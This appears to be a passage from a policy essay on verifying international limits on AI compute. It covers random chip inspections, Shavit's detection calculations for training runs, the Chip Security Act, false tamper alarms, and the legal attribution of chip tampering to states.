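Honest custodians should rarely need such excuses. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45% each year. That is far below the 5% assumed earlier for illustration. But it is only about five chips a year, which is too few to predict the rate elsewhere with much confidence.

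At an annual replacement rate of 0.45%, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have about 450 replacements a year. If the custodian had to report each one within a week, only about nine would be unrecorded at any time. A random sample of 300 would include one of them about 3% of the time, and three or more about three times in a million. It therefore seems reasonable to treat as suspect any sampled chip that the custodian can't produce and didn't report beforehand.

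The custodian could get around this rule by reporting altered chips as scrapped before the draw, which would remove them from every later sample. Fifty false reports a year might go unnoticed among 450 real ones, though a thousand would stand out. Requiring custodians to hand in dead chips would address this. Examining all 450 would add little work to a programme of 1,200 inspections a year, and it might reveal failed attempts at tampering.

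That leaves chips that have physically disappeared, for example in a fire or a theft. Shavit expects large losses by one owner to be rare and would have the inspecting body investigate whether the owner is lying. An investigation could take months while the missing chips were running somewhere else, so governments would probably also want a fixed annual allowance for such losses, low enough that a state couldn't build a useful cluster from the chips it covers.

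### Shavit's calculation for training runs

Shavit calculates how many chips to inspect from the size of a forbidden training run, not from a number of altered chips. Each chip would save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory at random times, about once every ten days. An inspector who found a fingerprint could demand records of the training that produced those weights. To hide a run, the state would therefore have to tamper with the chips it used, and inspectors would also check for tampering.

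A chip drawn for inspection exposes the run if it took part and saved at least one snapshot. Over 30 days, the chance that a participating chip saved at least one is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. This probability replaces d in the formula.

For an owner with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that a 90% chance of catching a GPT-3-sized training run within 30 days of its end would require about 24,300 inspections a year. Such a run could fit on about 120 H100s for a month. A run of about 10²⁵ operations would need about 3,800 H100s for a month, and the same chance of catching it would require only 771 inspections a year. Random inspection is therefore practical for catching frontier-sized runs but very expensive for catching small ones.

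Shavit also checked whether a state could avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. Making a run 100 times as long would reduce the chance of detection by less than 5%, because inspectors would have many more opportunities to find each chip. Using more chips for a shorter time would make detection more likely. These results agree with the chip-hours formula above, in which the number of altered chips cancels out.

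Several companies could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, perhaps on their government's orders. An audit of any one company would then find only a small share of its chips involved. Shavit proposes sampling the companies as if they were a single owner. For 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, catching runs of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the work would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

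This estimate is probably too low if the attacker is a state. Shavit expects most hardware attacks to damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide, and the formula has no term for tampering that inspectors overlook. The Los Alamos results with seals give little support for that expectation. If inspectors recognised only half of the altered chips, the number of inspectors needed would double to about 460. Inspectors who have to take enclosures apart may also fall short of the assumed rate of 1,000 chips a year.

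Shavit guarantees detection only for runs at least twice the legal limit, because a snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit can't show that the owner continued past it. Inspectors could close most of this gap by setting their own threshold at half the legal one.

### Missing chips and altered chips

Most current work on verifying exports deals with chips that are no longer where they should be. A state that tampers with chips in its own data centres does not need to move them, so the altered chips can pass even a perfect location check. The table compares what different checks would reveal.

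| Check | A chip that has left its registered site | An altered chip still at its registered site |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and reading serial numbers | Its absence, unless a replica with a copied label takes its place | Nothing |
| Timing the chip's replies | A wrong location, or no reply | Nothing |
| Demanding that the custodian send in the chip | Its absence, or a late arrival | Tampering, if someone examines the enclosure and the custodian had no time to restore it |
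| Examining randomly drawn chips on site | Its absence | Tampering, with probability d |

Timed replies are the best-known method. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its own key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,000 km of cable away. A slow reply proves little, because the custodian can route it along a detour. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They also warn that smugglers could use fast private cables to make a chip seem closer than it is, or take over one of the servers, and that the method can't locate chips in transit. Tee and Happel note that extracting the chip's key also defeats the method.

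Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared timed replies with physical inspections. Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of them, Jacob Feldgoise, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The team looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Across the five groups of methods it assessed, only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies.

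That result is strong evidence about smuggling. One estimate in the interview is that over 450,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025. The result doesn't apply to altered chips, because the simulation counted only diverted ones. Feldgoise himself considers inspections a useful supplement, especially for following up leads.

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that could be ready in about a year. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective but too labour-intensive for routine use, and remote video as less reliable because a custodian could stage the scene or fake the feed with AI. US prosecutors allege that smugglers fooled even on-site inspectors, using non-working replica servers with copied serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the equipment works and, where possible, to use a running chip's key to verify its identity.

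Some details of their plan would need to change to deal with a state that tampers with chips. The company would send in its inventory, a map of the racks and the names of its staff before each visit, so it would know that inspectors were coming. Filing this information on a regular schedule instead would avoid the warning. The plan has inspectors check labels and stickers for tampering, but they would also need to check the enclosures around the chips.

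Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests, which they rate as highly effective. BIS would name particular chips, and the custodian would have 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. BIS could lend replacements in the meantime. The CSET team, however, judged that mail-in inspections fall short on security. The assessments may differ partly because the check can serve different purposes. A two-day deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country, but it gives a well-equipped state time to restore an altered one. Inspectors could reduce that risk by sealing the chosen chips into transport containers themselves as soon as they reveal the list.

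### The Chip Security Act

The main US proposal, the Chip Security Act, also covers diverted chips. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Secretary of Commerce would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad, so that someone can reliably check whether they have gone to a prohibited destination. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the options include "periodic on-site audits or inventories".

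The bill would also require Commerce to write a rule, within the same year, on reporting to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted. The reports would cover evidence of tampering, but a company that only checks locations is unlikely to find any.

Rehman, who acknowledges having no legal background, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random. If a company knows when the auditors are coming, it can move incriminating equipment before they arrive. The objection is sound, and the problem is worse for missing chips than for altered ones, because a smuggler can put borrowed chips or replicas in the racks for a day, whereas a broken seal stays broken until someone manages to restore it. Still, the quoted definition doesn't prevent Commerce from requiring random draws. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, presents periodic audits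 as a way to accommodate data centres that can't respond to a remote server because they are cut off from outside networks.

Rehman also criticises the deadlines. The original bill gave Commerce 180 days for the first requirement, half as long as the committee's version. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, with two for an assessment and up to two more before Commerce requires them, if it chooses to. Commerce could also keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip, but it wouldn't have to. Without that record, inspectors would have no reliable list from which to draw a sample.

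In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, unproven and potentially unworkable. However, Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could certainly comply. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment on his account, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

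Nvidia's actions have since weakened the objection. On 30 November 2026 it announced that some specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply. This suggests that tracking works on a large scale when customers cooperate, but not that it would withstand a state with a laboratory.

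By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence authorisation act. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Senate's version already included it in November, and the Trump administration had by then commented on this and two related bills without endorsing them. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* cites unnamed people who said that the bills had changed very little and that the final text could appear within days. Congress still had to pass the whole act, as it has every year for half a century. If the committee's wording survives, Commerce will decide whether audits are random and whether anyone keeps a register.

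## Separating tampering from faults, repairs and false alarms

A mark on a chip can have an innocent cause. If a state has altered only a few chips in a large fleet, false alarms may outnumber real ones. Inspectors then need more than a count of alarms to tell whether anyone cheated.

### Innocent causes

Commercial security modules already raise tamper alarms for many reasons that don't involve an intruder. Entrust's *Physical Security* lists abnormal temperature, abnormal voltage, low battery voltage and sensor failure.

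Heat is an obvious problem in an AI data centre. In one cluster described in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), training certain models warmed the server room by about 5°C, and overheated GPUs tended to produce memory and link errors. Batteries are another problem. Entrust guarantees the backup batteries for tamper detection in some HSM models for at least three years, according to its *Physical security of the HSM*. If a custodian installed 25,000 trays in the same month, many of their batteries would probably run down at about the same time.

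Ordinary maintenance can also look like an attack. According to Thales' *System Behavior with Hardware Tamper Events*, technicians can safely clean the air filter of one module, but if they open the panel behind it to reach the fans, the module registers this as tampering.

Sensors and enclosures also change with age. With radio sensing, an ageing computer may come to look like one that someone has opened. Staat and colleagues suggest gradually updating the reference measurement, but warn that this needs study because it could enable new attacks. Presumably an intruder could make changes slowly enough that each new reference would include them. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a similar problem with PUF envelopes. Changes in the environment alter the measured capacitances, so the device has to correct small errors before it derives its key.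 If it corrects too few, it cannot derive the key when the enclosure is warm, but if it corrects too many, a careful intrusion may go unnoticed.

Shaking or cold during transport can make an enclosure falsely report tampering, and so can a manufacturing fault. In 2021, the home alarm maker Qolsys warned that a batch of its modules might report tampering at random and offered to exchange them (*NOTICE REGARDING FALSE TAMPER EVENTS ON IQ HARDWIRE 16-F*). A firmware bug could cause false reports in every enclosure running the same version.

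### How often AI hardware fails

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the best-known source of failure data, reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 run on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned, for instance for firmware upgrades. Meta attributed about 78% of the 419 unplanned interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. It attributed 58.7% of the 419 to GPUs, which is roughly one GPU-related interruption a year for every ten GPUs.

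*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. The earlier Llama 3 run had a rate of about 3.8 unexpected interruptions, assuming eight GPUs to a server. Faulty GPU computation had fallen from the leading cause of interruptions to fourth, behind memory faults, faults in devices on the servers' internal connections, and communication timeouts. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes, or about 29,000 a year.

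Many failures need no repair. *Leto* (2026) cites data from 19 large ByteDance jobs in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which it resolved 73%. By contrast, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. Differences this large suggest that a false-alarm rate measured at one site may not apply at another.

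These figures mostly count interrupted training jobs, and none is a false-alarm rate for enclosures. A memory error can stop a job without disturbing a seal, while a dead sensor battery or a knock from a trolley could raise an alarm without stopping the job. Failure data are still useful for planning because some failures lead to repairs, which disturb enclosures. If one in 300 of the 29,000 failures led to a false alarm, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have about 100 false alarms a year from this cause alone.

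### Published false-alarm rates

The few published false-alarm rates for enclosures come from laboratory tests of radio sensing and don't show what would happen in a large fleet. The ten-day server trial had no false alarms only because Staat and colleagues chose the threshold to avoid them. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, ten days without a false alarm on one server would show with 95% confidence only that false alarms occur less than about 110 times a year. To show that fewer than 0.1% of enclosures raise a false alarm each year, testers would need to run about 3,000 enclosures for a year without one.

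Shaygan Tabar and colleagues achieved a 2.4% false alarm rate with a fan running. That would be tolerable if an inspector took one measurement per visit and could repeat it, but an enclosure that measured itself every hour would raise about 210 false alarms a year.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose engineers do much better than this, and only 0.1% of untouched chips raise an alarm in a year. A fleet of 100,000 would then produce about 100 false alarms a year. If the alarms are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, the square root of 100, so there would be between 80 and 120 false alarms in most years.

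If a state alters 20 chips and the sensors detect 90% of them, the expected number of alarms rises by 18 to about 118, an excess of 1.8 standard deviations. A fleet with no tampering would reach that number in about one year out of 25. If governments monitored ten such fleets, at least one would probably reach it by chance in about a third of years. Of the 118 alarms, 18, or about 15%, come from tampering, so an accusation based on a single alarm would usually be wrong.

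If the state alters 1,000 chips, it adds 900 alarms. About 90% of all alarms then come from tampering, and the total is 90 standard deviations above the number expected without tampering.

These calculations are too optimistic if false alarms share a cause. At Meta, 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numerical results came from just seven servers. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found that GPU errors often came in bursts of the same log message. They merged identical messages from one GPU if they were no more than five seconds apart. Two different alarms from one chip may also have a single cause, because one kind of fault can produce another. When communication with a GPU's power-management unit failed, a memory-management error followed 82% of the time.

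Uncertainty about the normal rate of false alarms also weakens the inference. A trial of 10,000 enclosures would produce about ten false alarms in a year, enough to estimate the rate only to within roughly a third. The table shows what happens if false alarms arrive in groups of ten, for example because a delivery was dropped, or if the normal rate is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 20%.

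| False alarms in untouched chips | Standard deviation | Excess from 20 altered chips | Excess from 1,000 altered chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, with a known rate | 10 | 1.8 standard deviations | 90 |
| In groups of ten, with a known rate | 32 | 0.6 | 28 |
| Independent, with an uncertain rate | 22 | 0.8 | 40 |
| In groups of ten, with an uncertain rate | 37 | 0.5 | 24 |

The last column is less conclusive than it looks because it leaves out rare events that affect thousands of chips at once. If one enclosure in ten from a batch of 9,000 had a faulty sensor, that would also add 900 alarms. The machine that Cui and colleagues studied had eight system-wide outages in two and a half years, one of them after a tornado made the power supply fluctuate. Even when the excess of alarms is very large, investigators should therefore look for a shared cause before concluding that anyone tampered.

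### From an alarm to a finding

Inspectors can resolve much of this uncertainty by examining the chips behind the alarms. They should start with cheap checks that destroy nothing:

1. **Preserve the chip.** Inspectors and the custodian save the sensor readings and logs, photograph the tray and seal it in a container. Nobody should restart the chip to see whether the alarm goes away, because that could erase evidence. The custodian gets a replacement so that work can continue.
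2. **Check the records.** Inspectors look for a repair, a power failure or a hot day that matches the time of the alarm. A repair notice counts for much more if the custodian filed it before the alarm.
3. **Compare the chip with others.** They check whether chips from the same batch, at the same site or with the same firmware raised alarms too.
4. **Examine it in a laboratory.** Specialists look for altered circuits, tool marks and replaced parts, and try to reproduce the innocent explanations.
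5. **Declare tampering.** Inspectors do this only if they find positive signs of interference that the innocent explanations don't account for.

The comparison in the third step should show alarms from a bad batch wherever its enclosures are in use, including in other countries, which would help to clear the custodian. A cluster of alarms at one site is ambiguous, because poor cooling and a secret workshop would both produce one. Inspectors could distinguish the two by placing their own untouched dummy trays at the site. If the dummies also raised alarms, the cause would probably be the environment.

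Data-centre engineers face similar ambiguities. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced 62 cases of the same symptom, illegal memory access in large jobs, to the infrastructure in 21 cases and to users' own code in 41. Finding the GPUs behind one intermittent computing error took more than eight hours of stress testing. Meta's investigations of numerical faults lasted from several hours to several days. Meta also built a tool that runs the same fixed training task on many servers and flags any whose results differ. This could help inspectors find faulty chips, but an altered chip might well compute correctly.

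Suppose investigators use records and comparisons to check the 118 alarms from the fleet with 20 altered chips, and they correctly dismiss 80% of the false alarms but also wrongly dismiss 5% of the real ones. That leaves 20 false alarms and about 17 real ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are real. If the laboratory then recognises 95% of altered chips and mistakes 1% of untouched ones for altered, it will correctly identify about 16 altered chips and misidentify an average of 0.2 untouched ones. About 99% of its findings of tampering would be correct.

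On these assumptions, an honest custodian would still face a wrongful finding about once every five years. Requiring at least two confirmed chips before accusing a state would reduce this to about once in 57 years, provided the laboratory's errors are independent. This requirement would hardly protect a state that had altered 20 chips. Having several parties examine the chips would help catch errors that one laboratory makes repeatedly.

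### Why a closer look needs less evidence

ByteDance isolates suspect machines before it knows exactly what is wrong, and accepts that it will remove some healthy ones. Wan and colleagues justify this on the grounds that thousands of GPUs would otherwise sit idle while engineers search for the cause. Inspectors can likewise remove a suspect tray before they know what is wrong with it, because taking a healthy tray out of service for a few days does little harm if the custodian has a replacement.

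Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, C the cost of examining an untouched chip and V the net benefit of examining an altered one. An examination is worthwhile if

p > C / (C + V)

If C is $10,000 and V is $1 million, inspectors should examine any chip with more than about a 1% chance of having been altered. In the example, the average alarm indicates a 15% chance, which is far above that threshold but far below the 75% confidence the defender needed before retaliating in one of the deterrence examples. Using a single threshold for both decisions would mean either ignoring most real alarms or making many false accusations, and wrongful punishment also weakens the incentive to comply.

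A lower threshold for examination is politically safe only if an examination doesn't count as an accusation. Inspectors could make examinations routine by including some chips that raised no alarm, which would also show how often the laboratory makes mistakes.

### A custodian that causes false alarms

A custodian that wants to hide real breaks among false alarms could let rooms overheat, neglect batteries or, with radio sensing, transmit interference, all without letting its technicians damage enclosures. Staat and colleagues argue that jamming gives an attacker no advantage because it triggers the tamper response. That is right for a thief who wants the keys inside, but this custodian may want to trigger the response.

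Suppose the custodian raises false alarms from 100 to 1,000 a year. The 18 real ones are now less than 2% of the total, too few to stand out from the normal variation. A laboratory that can examine only 200 chips a year will miss most of the altered ones. But if inspectors choose those 200 at random from all 1,018 alarms, there is about a 98% chance that the laboratory will receive at least one altered chip. Deliberate false alarms therefore work much better against a count of alarms than against random laboratory examinations.

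The random choice has to include alarms that the records seem to explain. A custodian that plans ahead can file a repair notice for each altered chip, and the records would then wrongly clear far more than the 5% of real alarms assumed earlier. The custodian could also destroy the altered chips before anyone examines them, so inspectors should treat unexplained destruction after an alarm as suspicious in itself.

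An agreement could also penalize high alarm rates without treating them as proof of tampering. If alarms exceeded an agreed annual number, the custodian might have to pay for the examinations and accept more inspections. Chips with unresolved alarms would stay out of service, so a custodian that caused 1,000 alarms would lose the use of up to 1,000 chips, which might be as many as it hoped to alter. Honest custodians would need relief from these charges if the manufacturer or someone else was responsible for the alarms.

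### If an alarm disables the chip

False alarms cost much more if the chip reacts by disabling itself. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to disable a chip permanently, including a capacitor that sends a destructive voltage through it and a reactive material that burns critical parts. At $30,000 a chip, 100 false alarms a year would destroy $3 million of hardware, or 0.1% of the fleet's value. That may be bearable, but a cooling failure that set off every enclosure in a room of 10,000 chips would destroy $300 million of hardware at once.

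Petrie and Aarne also suggest giving each enclosure several sensors that can trigger the response independently, so that an intruder can't defeat them all by attacking one part. If each enclosure had ten sensors, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a year, the annual losses would rise to almost $30 million. Requiring signals from two sensors would prevent most false alarms from isolated errors, but an intruder would then have to disable only nine of the ten. It would also do little to prevent false alarms from overheating, which affects many sensors at the same time.

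A false alarm does less harm if the lock is temporary. By default, the modules described in Thales' *Tamper Events* lock when they detect tampering and resume normal operation only after a security officer clears the alarm. Governed chips could likewise stay locked until the inspectors approve unlocking them. This should be enough against a covert attacker, who has to account for every locked chip, but an open attacker could work on the locked chips in a laboratory for as long as it liked.

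Permanently disabling chips after an alarm would at least discourage a custodian from causing false alarms, since the custodian would lose a chip each time. But if jamming or a brief disturbance of the power supply could set off the enclosures, a hostile third state could destroy a rival's chips without opening a tray.

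## Attributing a break to a state

A laboratory can confirm that someone altered a chip without learning anything about the culprit. To blame a state, investigators have to answer four questions:

1. Which chip is it?
2. Where and when did someone alter it?
3. Who did the work?
4. On whose authority did they do it?

The worked example put the chance of correct attribution, A, at 0.6. A would have that value if investigators had a 99% chance of identifying the chip, a 95% chance of establishing the place and time, and an 80% chance of answering each of the other two questions, about the people involved and their orders. Those two questions would account for almost all the doubt, since certainty about both would raise A to 0.94.

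*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty on three levels, rather than a technical problem that investigators either solve or don't. On the tactical level, analysts work out how the attack functioned. On the operational level, they piece together the whole operation and a profile of the attacker. On the strategic level, leaders decide who was responsible and why, and how much certainty they need depends partly on what is at stake. For chips, laboratories would do most of the tactical work but could contribute little to the strategic judgement. Egloff's *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* gives some reason for optimism about the process as a whole, observing that states have become better at it and have attributed much of the significant cyber activity.

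### What a known custodian is worth

A registered chip in a declared data centre gives investigators a better start than most cyberattacks do.

| Question | Registered chip in a declared facility | Typical cyberattack | Smuggled or resold chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which device? | Serial number and key match the register | The victim knows its own machines, but not the attacker's | Serial number, unless someone has swapped the label |
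| Where and when? | Probably at the recorded site, since the last clean inspection | Often through servers in several countries | Anywhere, since the last reliable record |
| Who did it? | Probably someone with access to the site | Almost anyone with the skill | Any of several holders |
| On whose authority? | Open | Open | Open |

Evidence is harder to gather for an altered chip than for a cyberattack. The victim of a cyberattack usually holds many of the logs and wants to find the culprit. With an altered chip, the main suspect holds the door records, camera footage and repair log, and employs most of the witnesses. Investigators therefore need copies of these records made before the alteration is discovered.

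Smuggling removes the advantage of knowing who has custody of a chip. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, as Feldgoise explains in Tavenner's interview. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* describes an alleged scheme in which a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which then went to China in unmarked boxes. A register would still list that company as the custodian. If an altered chip from one of those servers turned up in a Chinese laboratory, the company, the brokers, the carriers and the final user would all have had an opportunity to alter it.

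Leasing causes a milder version of the same problem. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes US-based companies with Chinese owners that leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. The register should therefore list both the custodian and the user of a leased chip, since they may answer to different governments.

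### Whom US prosecutors have charged

The US smuggling cases show that prosecutors can bring charges and win guilty pleas without blaming a state. By November 2026, prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The main cases name individuals and sometimes a company. In 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

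In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, over the $2.5 billion worth of servers. Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, and Super Micro is not a defendant (The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). In another case that month, prosecutors also charged three individuals, over chips bound for China through Thailand (Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*).

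The case against Greg Lui, a Californian businessman, comes closest to accusing a state. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that he sold servers with Nvidia chips to the Chinese government. They charged him with conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering, but did not charge China.

That doesn't clear China, because US criminal courts try people and companies, and a government that buys smuggled goods may or may not have organised the smuggling. Export controls are also American law, so unless China has promised other states not to obtain the chips, proof that it ordered the smuggling would not by itself show that it broke an international obligation. The same would apply if a state tampered with chips it had never agreed to leave alone.

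The investigations have been better at establishing who did the work. In Lui's case, prosecutors cite bank records and an email in which an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian official that 27 servers had gone on to China. In the Super Micro case, surveillance cameras recorded people using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummy servers. Similar records would also help with altered chips, if investigators could get them from the suspected state.

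### Proving that the state did it

The usual legal test comes from the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission (2001) drafted for the United Nations. Courts and governments often rely on the articles, although they are not a treaty. Under them, a state is responsible if an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

Article 4 attributes to a state everything its organs do in that capacity. An organ can be a ministry, an army unit or a local authority. A state also can't escape responsibility by giving one of its organs separate legal personality. If technicians at a military laboratory altered the chips as part of their work, investigators would not need to find an order from the head of government.

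Under Article 7, the state remains responsible even if its officials exceeded their authority or disobeyed instructions. In its commentary, the International Law Commission cites the case of two Mexican officers who tried to extort money from a French national, took him to their barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because they had acted under cover of their official status. The Spanish government gave a practical reason for such a rule in 1898, when it argued that it was usually impossible to prove whether an agent had acted on orders. A state can therefore rarely excuse tampering at a government laboratory by blaming a disobedient official.

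Most large AI data centres belong to companies, however, and a private company's conduct is not normally an act of the state. Article 8 makes an exception if the people involved acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice interpreted control narrowly in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States over its support for the contra rebels. The court held the United States responsible for its own support but not for the contras' abuses, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they occurred.

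The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted "overall control" of an armed group, which includes helping to plan and supervise its operations. But the International Law Commission notes that the tribunal dealt with individual criminal responsibility, so its test doesn't simply replace effective control.

State ownership of a company isn't enough to attribute its conduct to the state either. The Commission's commentary describes a state-owned oil company that seized property. A tribunal did not attribute the seizure to the state, because there was no evidence that the state had used its ownership to direct the company to seize the property. In other cases, tribunals attributed a company's conduct to a state that had used its control of the company to achieve a particular result. For chips, subsidies or a government seat on the board would probably not be enough. Investigators would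 need evidence that officials told the company to alter the chips or controlled the operation. Much of that evidence would have to come from intelligence, which governments may not want to disclose.

A state can also be responsible for failing to act. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters because Albania knew, or must have known, about them and warned nobody. An agreement on chips could require each state to prevent tampering at its companies' data centres. Other governments would then have to show that the state had neglected this duty, which is easier than finding evidence that it ordered the tampering but still open to dispute.

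### Making the state answerable for its custody

States can also agree on a stricter rule in advance. The International Law Commission's rules on attribution allow this because they apply in the absence of "a specific undertaking or guarantee", and Article 55 lets special rules override them. Each state could accept responsibility for every unexplained break in a chip that is held by the state or by a company under its jurisdiction. Inspectors would have to show that someone altered a registered chip while it was in that custody. The state would then have to explain the break, with evidence, by a deadline.

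Such a rule removes the need to establish who did the work and who ordered it. In the example, A would rise from 0.6 to 0.94. If the chance of wrongful punishment stayed at 5%, the loss needed to deter the state would fall from 4.3 to about 2.5 times its gain. But the rule would also punish innocent states more often, for breaks they could neither prevent nor explain. If their chance of punishment rose above about 21%, the rule would deter tampering less than requiring proof of state involvement would.

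An agreement can accommodate theft fairly easily. Suppose thieves take 20 chips from a warehouse and alter them elsewhere. If the state reports the theft at once, the agreement should treat the chips as lost, because the alterations happened outside the state's custody. If the state mentions the theft only after inspectors ask for the chips, the agreement should hold the state responsible for them. The low annual allowance for losses would limit staged thefts.

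Sabotage is a harder case because if a foreign agent broke open enclosures in a rival's data centre, a strict rule would penalise the rival on top of the damage, making sabotage more attractive. The agreement could excuse breaks that the custodian discovers and reports before the inspectors draw their sample, provided it hands over the chips and the relevant footage. A cheating custodian might try to pass off its own tampering as sabotage, but it would lose the chips. A custodian that failed to notice real sabotage would still be held responsible.

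Exempting rogue employees seems unwise. The custodian chooses its staff, controls their access and can watch them, while foreign inspectors can do none of this. A state that wanted to cheat could also give orders orally and later claim the technicians had gone rogue. Under Article 7, states are already responsible for the acts of officials who disobey orders, and the custody rule would extend a similar principle to the staff of private companies.

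If a state is held responsible only because the chips were in its custody, it might face sanctions for tampering it had no part in. In most cases that would be unfair, and few states would sign an agreement that allowed it. A finding based only on custody should therefore have limited consequences, such as losing the altered chips, paying for the investigation and accepting more inspections. Governments could reserve severe penalties for cases where they can also show that the state was involved.

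Article 23 normally excuses a state when an irresistible or unforeseen event makes it impossible to comply, but not if the state has assumed the risk of that event. A state that accepted all the risk might therefore have no defence left, so the agreement should specify which thefts and acts of sabotage remain excusable.

### Testing the denials

A state that wants to avoid severe penalties will offer another explanation for the altered chips. Several likely explanations depend on how many chips someone altered, and the original sample is too small to estimate that number precisely. Three altered chips in a sample of 300 are consistent with about 200 to 2,900 altered chips in a fleet of 100,000, at 95% confidence. If inspectors then examined 3,000 chips and found 30 altered ones, the range would narrow to about 700 to 1,400. Inspectors should therefore examine many more chips after they first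 find tampering.

**A state may blame a rogue operator.** If each chip takes a day on an ion beam workstation, one employee could alter ten chips in two weeks, but 1,000 would take about four years of working days. The altered chips are also of little use unless someone runs them, and a thousand accelerators can draw more than a megawatt, which other staff would probably notice. Large numbers of altered chips, identical workmanship and a shared computing job all make a lone operator less likely. The state's denial is more credible if only a few chips were altered, the employee received private payments and the false records were designed to deceive the employee's own managers. Letting outsiders question the suspect also makes the denial more credible.

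Even a large and uniform scheme may not involve a state. Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emission controls only during them. In October 2015 the head of its American business blamed "a couple of software engineers". But the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017, and prosecutors there later charged its former chief executive.

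The German state of Lower Saxony held a fifth of the votes in Volkswagen, but a shareholding is not evidence that a government ordered the fraud. A thousand identical alterations could likewise be a company's own scheme to escape restrictions on its chips. Evidence of state authority would include the use of a government laboratory, a payment from a ministry, or a written instruction. If a government agency received the resulting model, that would also be suspicious, though the agency might not have known how the company trained it.

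**A contractor.** Investigators can compare sites in different countries that use the same maintenance firm. If altered chips turn up wherever a particular crew has worked, the contractor may have run its own scheme or worked for a third state. If they turn up only in one country, a customer there is a more likely instigator. Contracts and payments would help tell these explanations apart, much more than a denial from the customer's managers would. Super Micro has said that its current senior management didn't know about the alleged smuggling, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. That may well be true, but guilty managers would probably say the same.

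**Thieves.** A thief wants to sell or use a chip, and has little reason to alter it, repair its seal and return it to its rack. Finding an altered chip at its registered site therefore counts strongly against this denial. A theft report from before the draw, signs of a break-in or attempts to resell the chips would support it.

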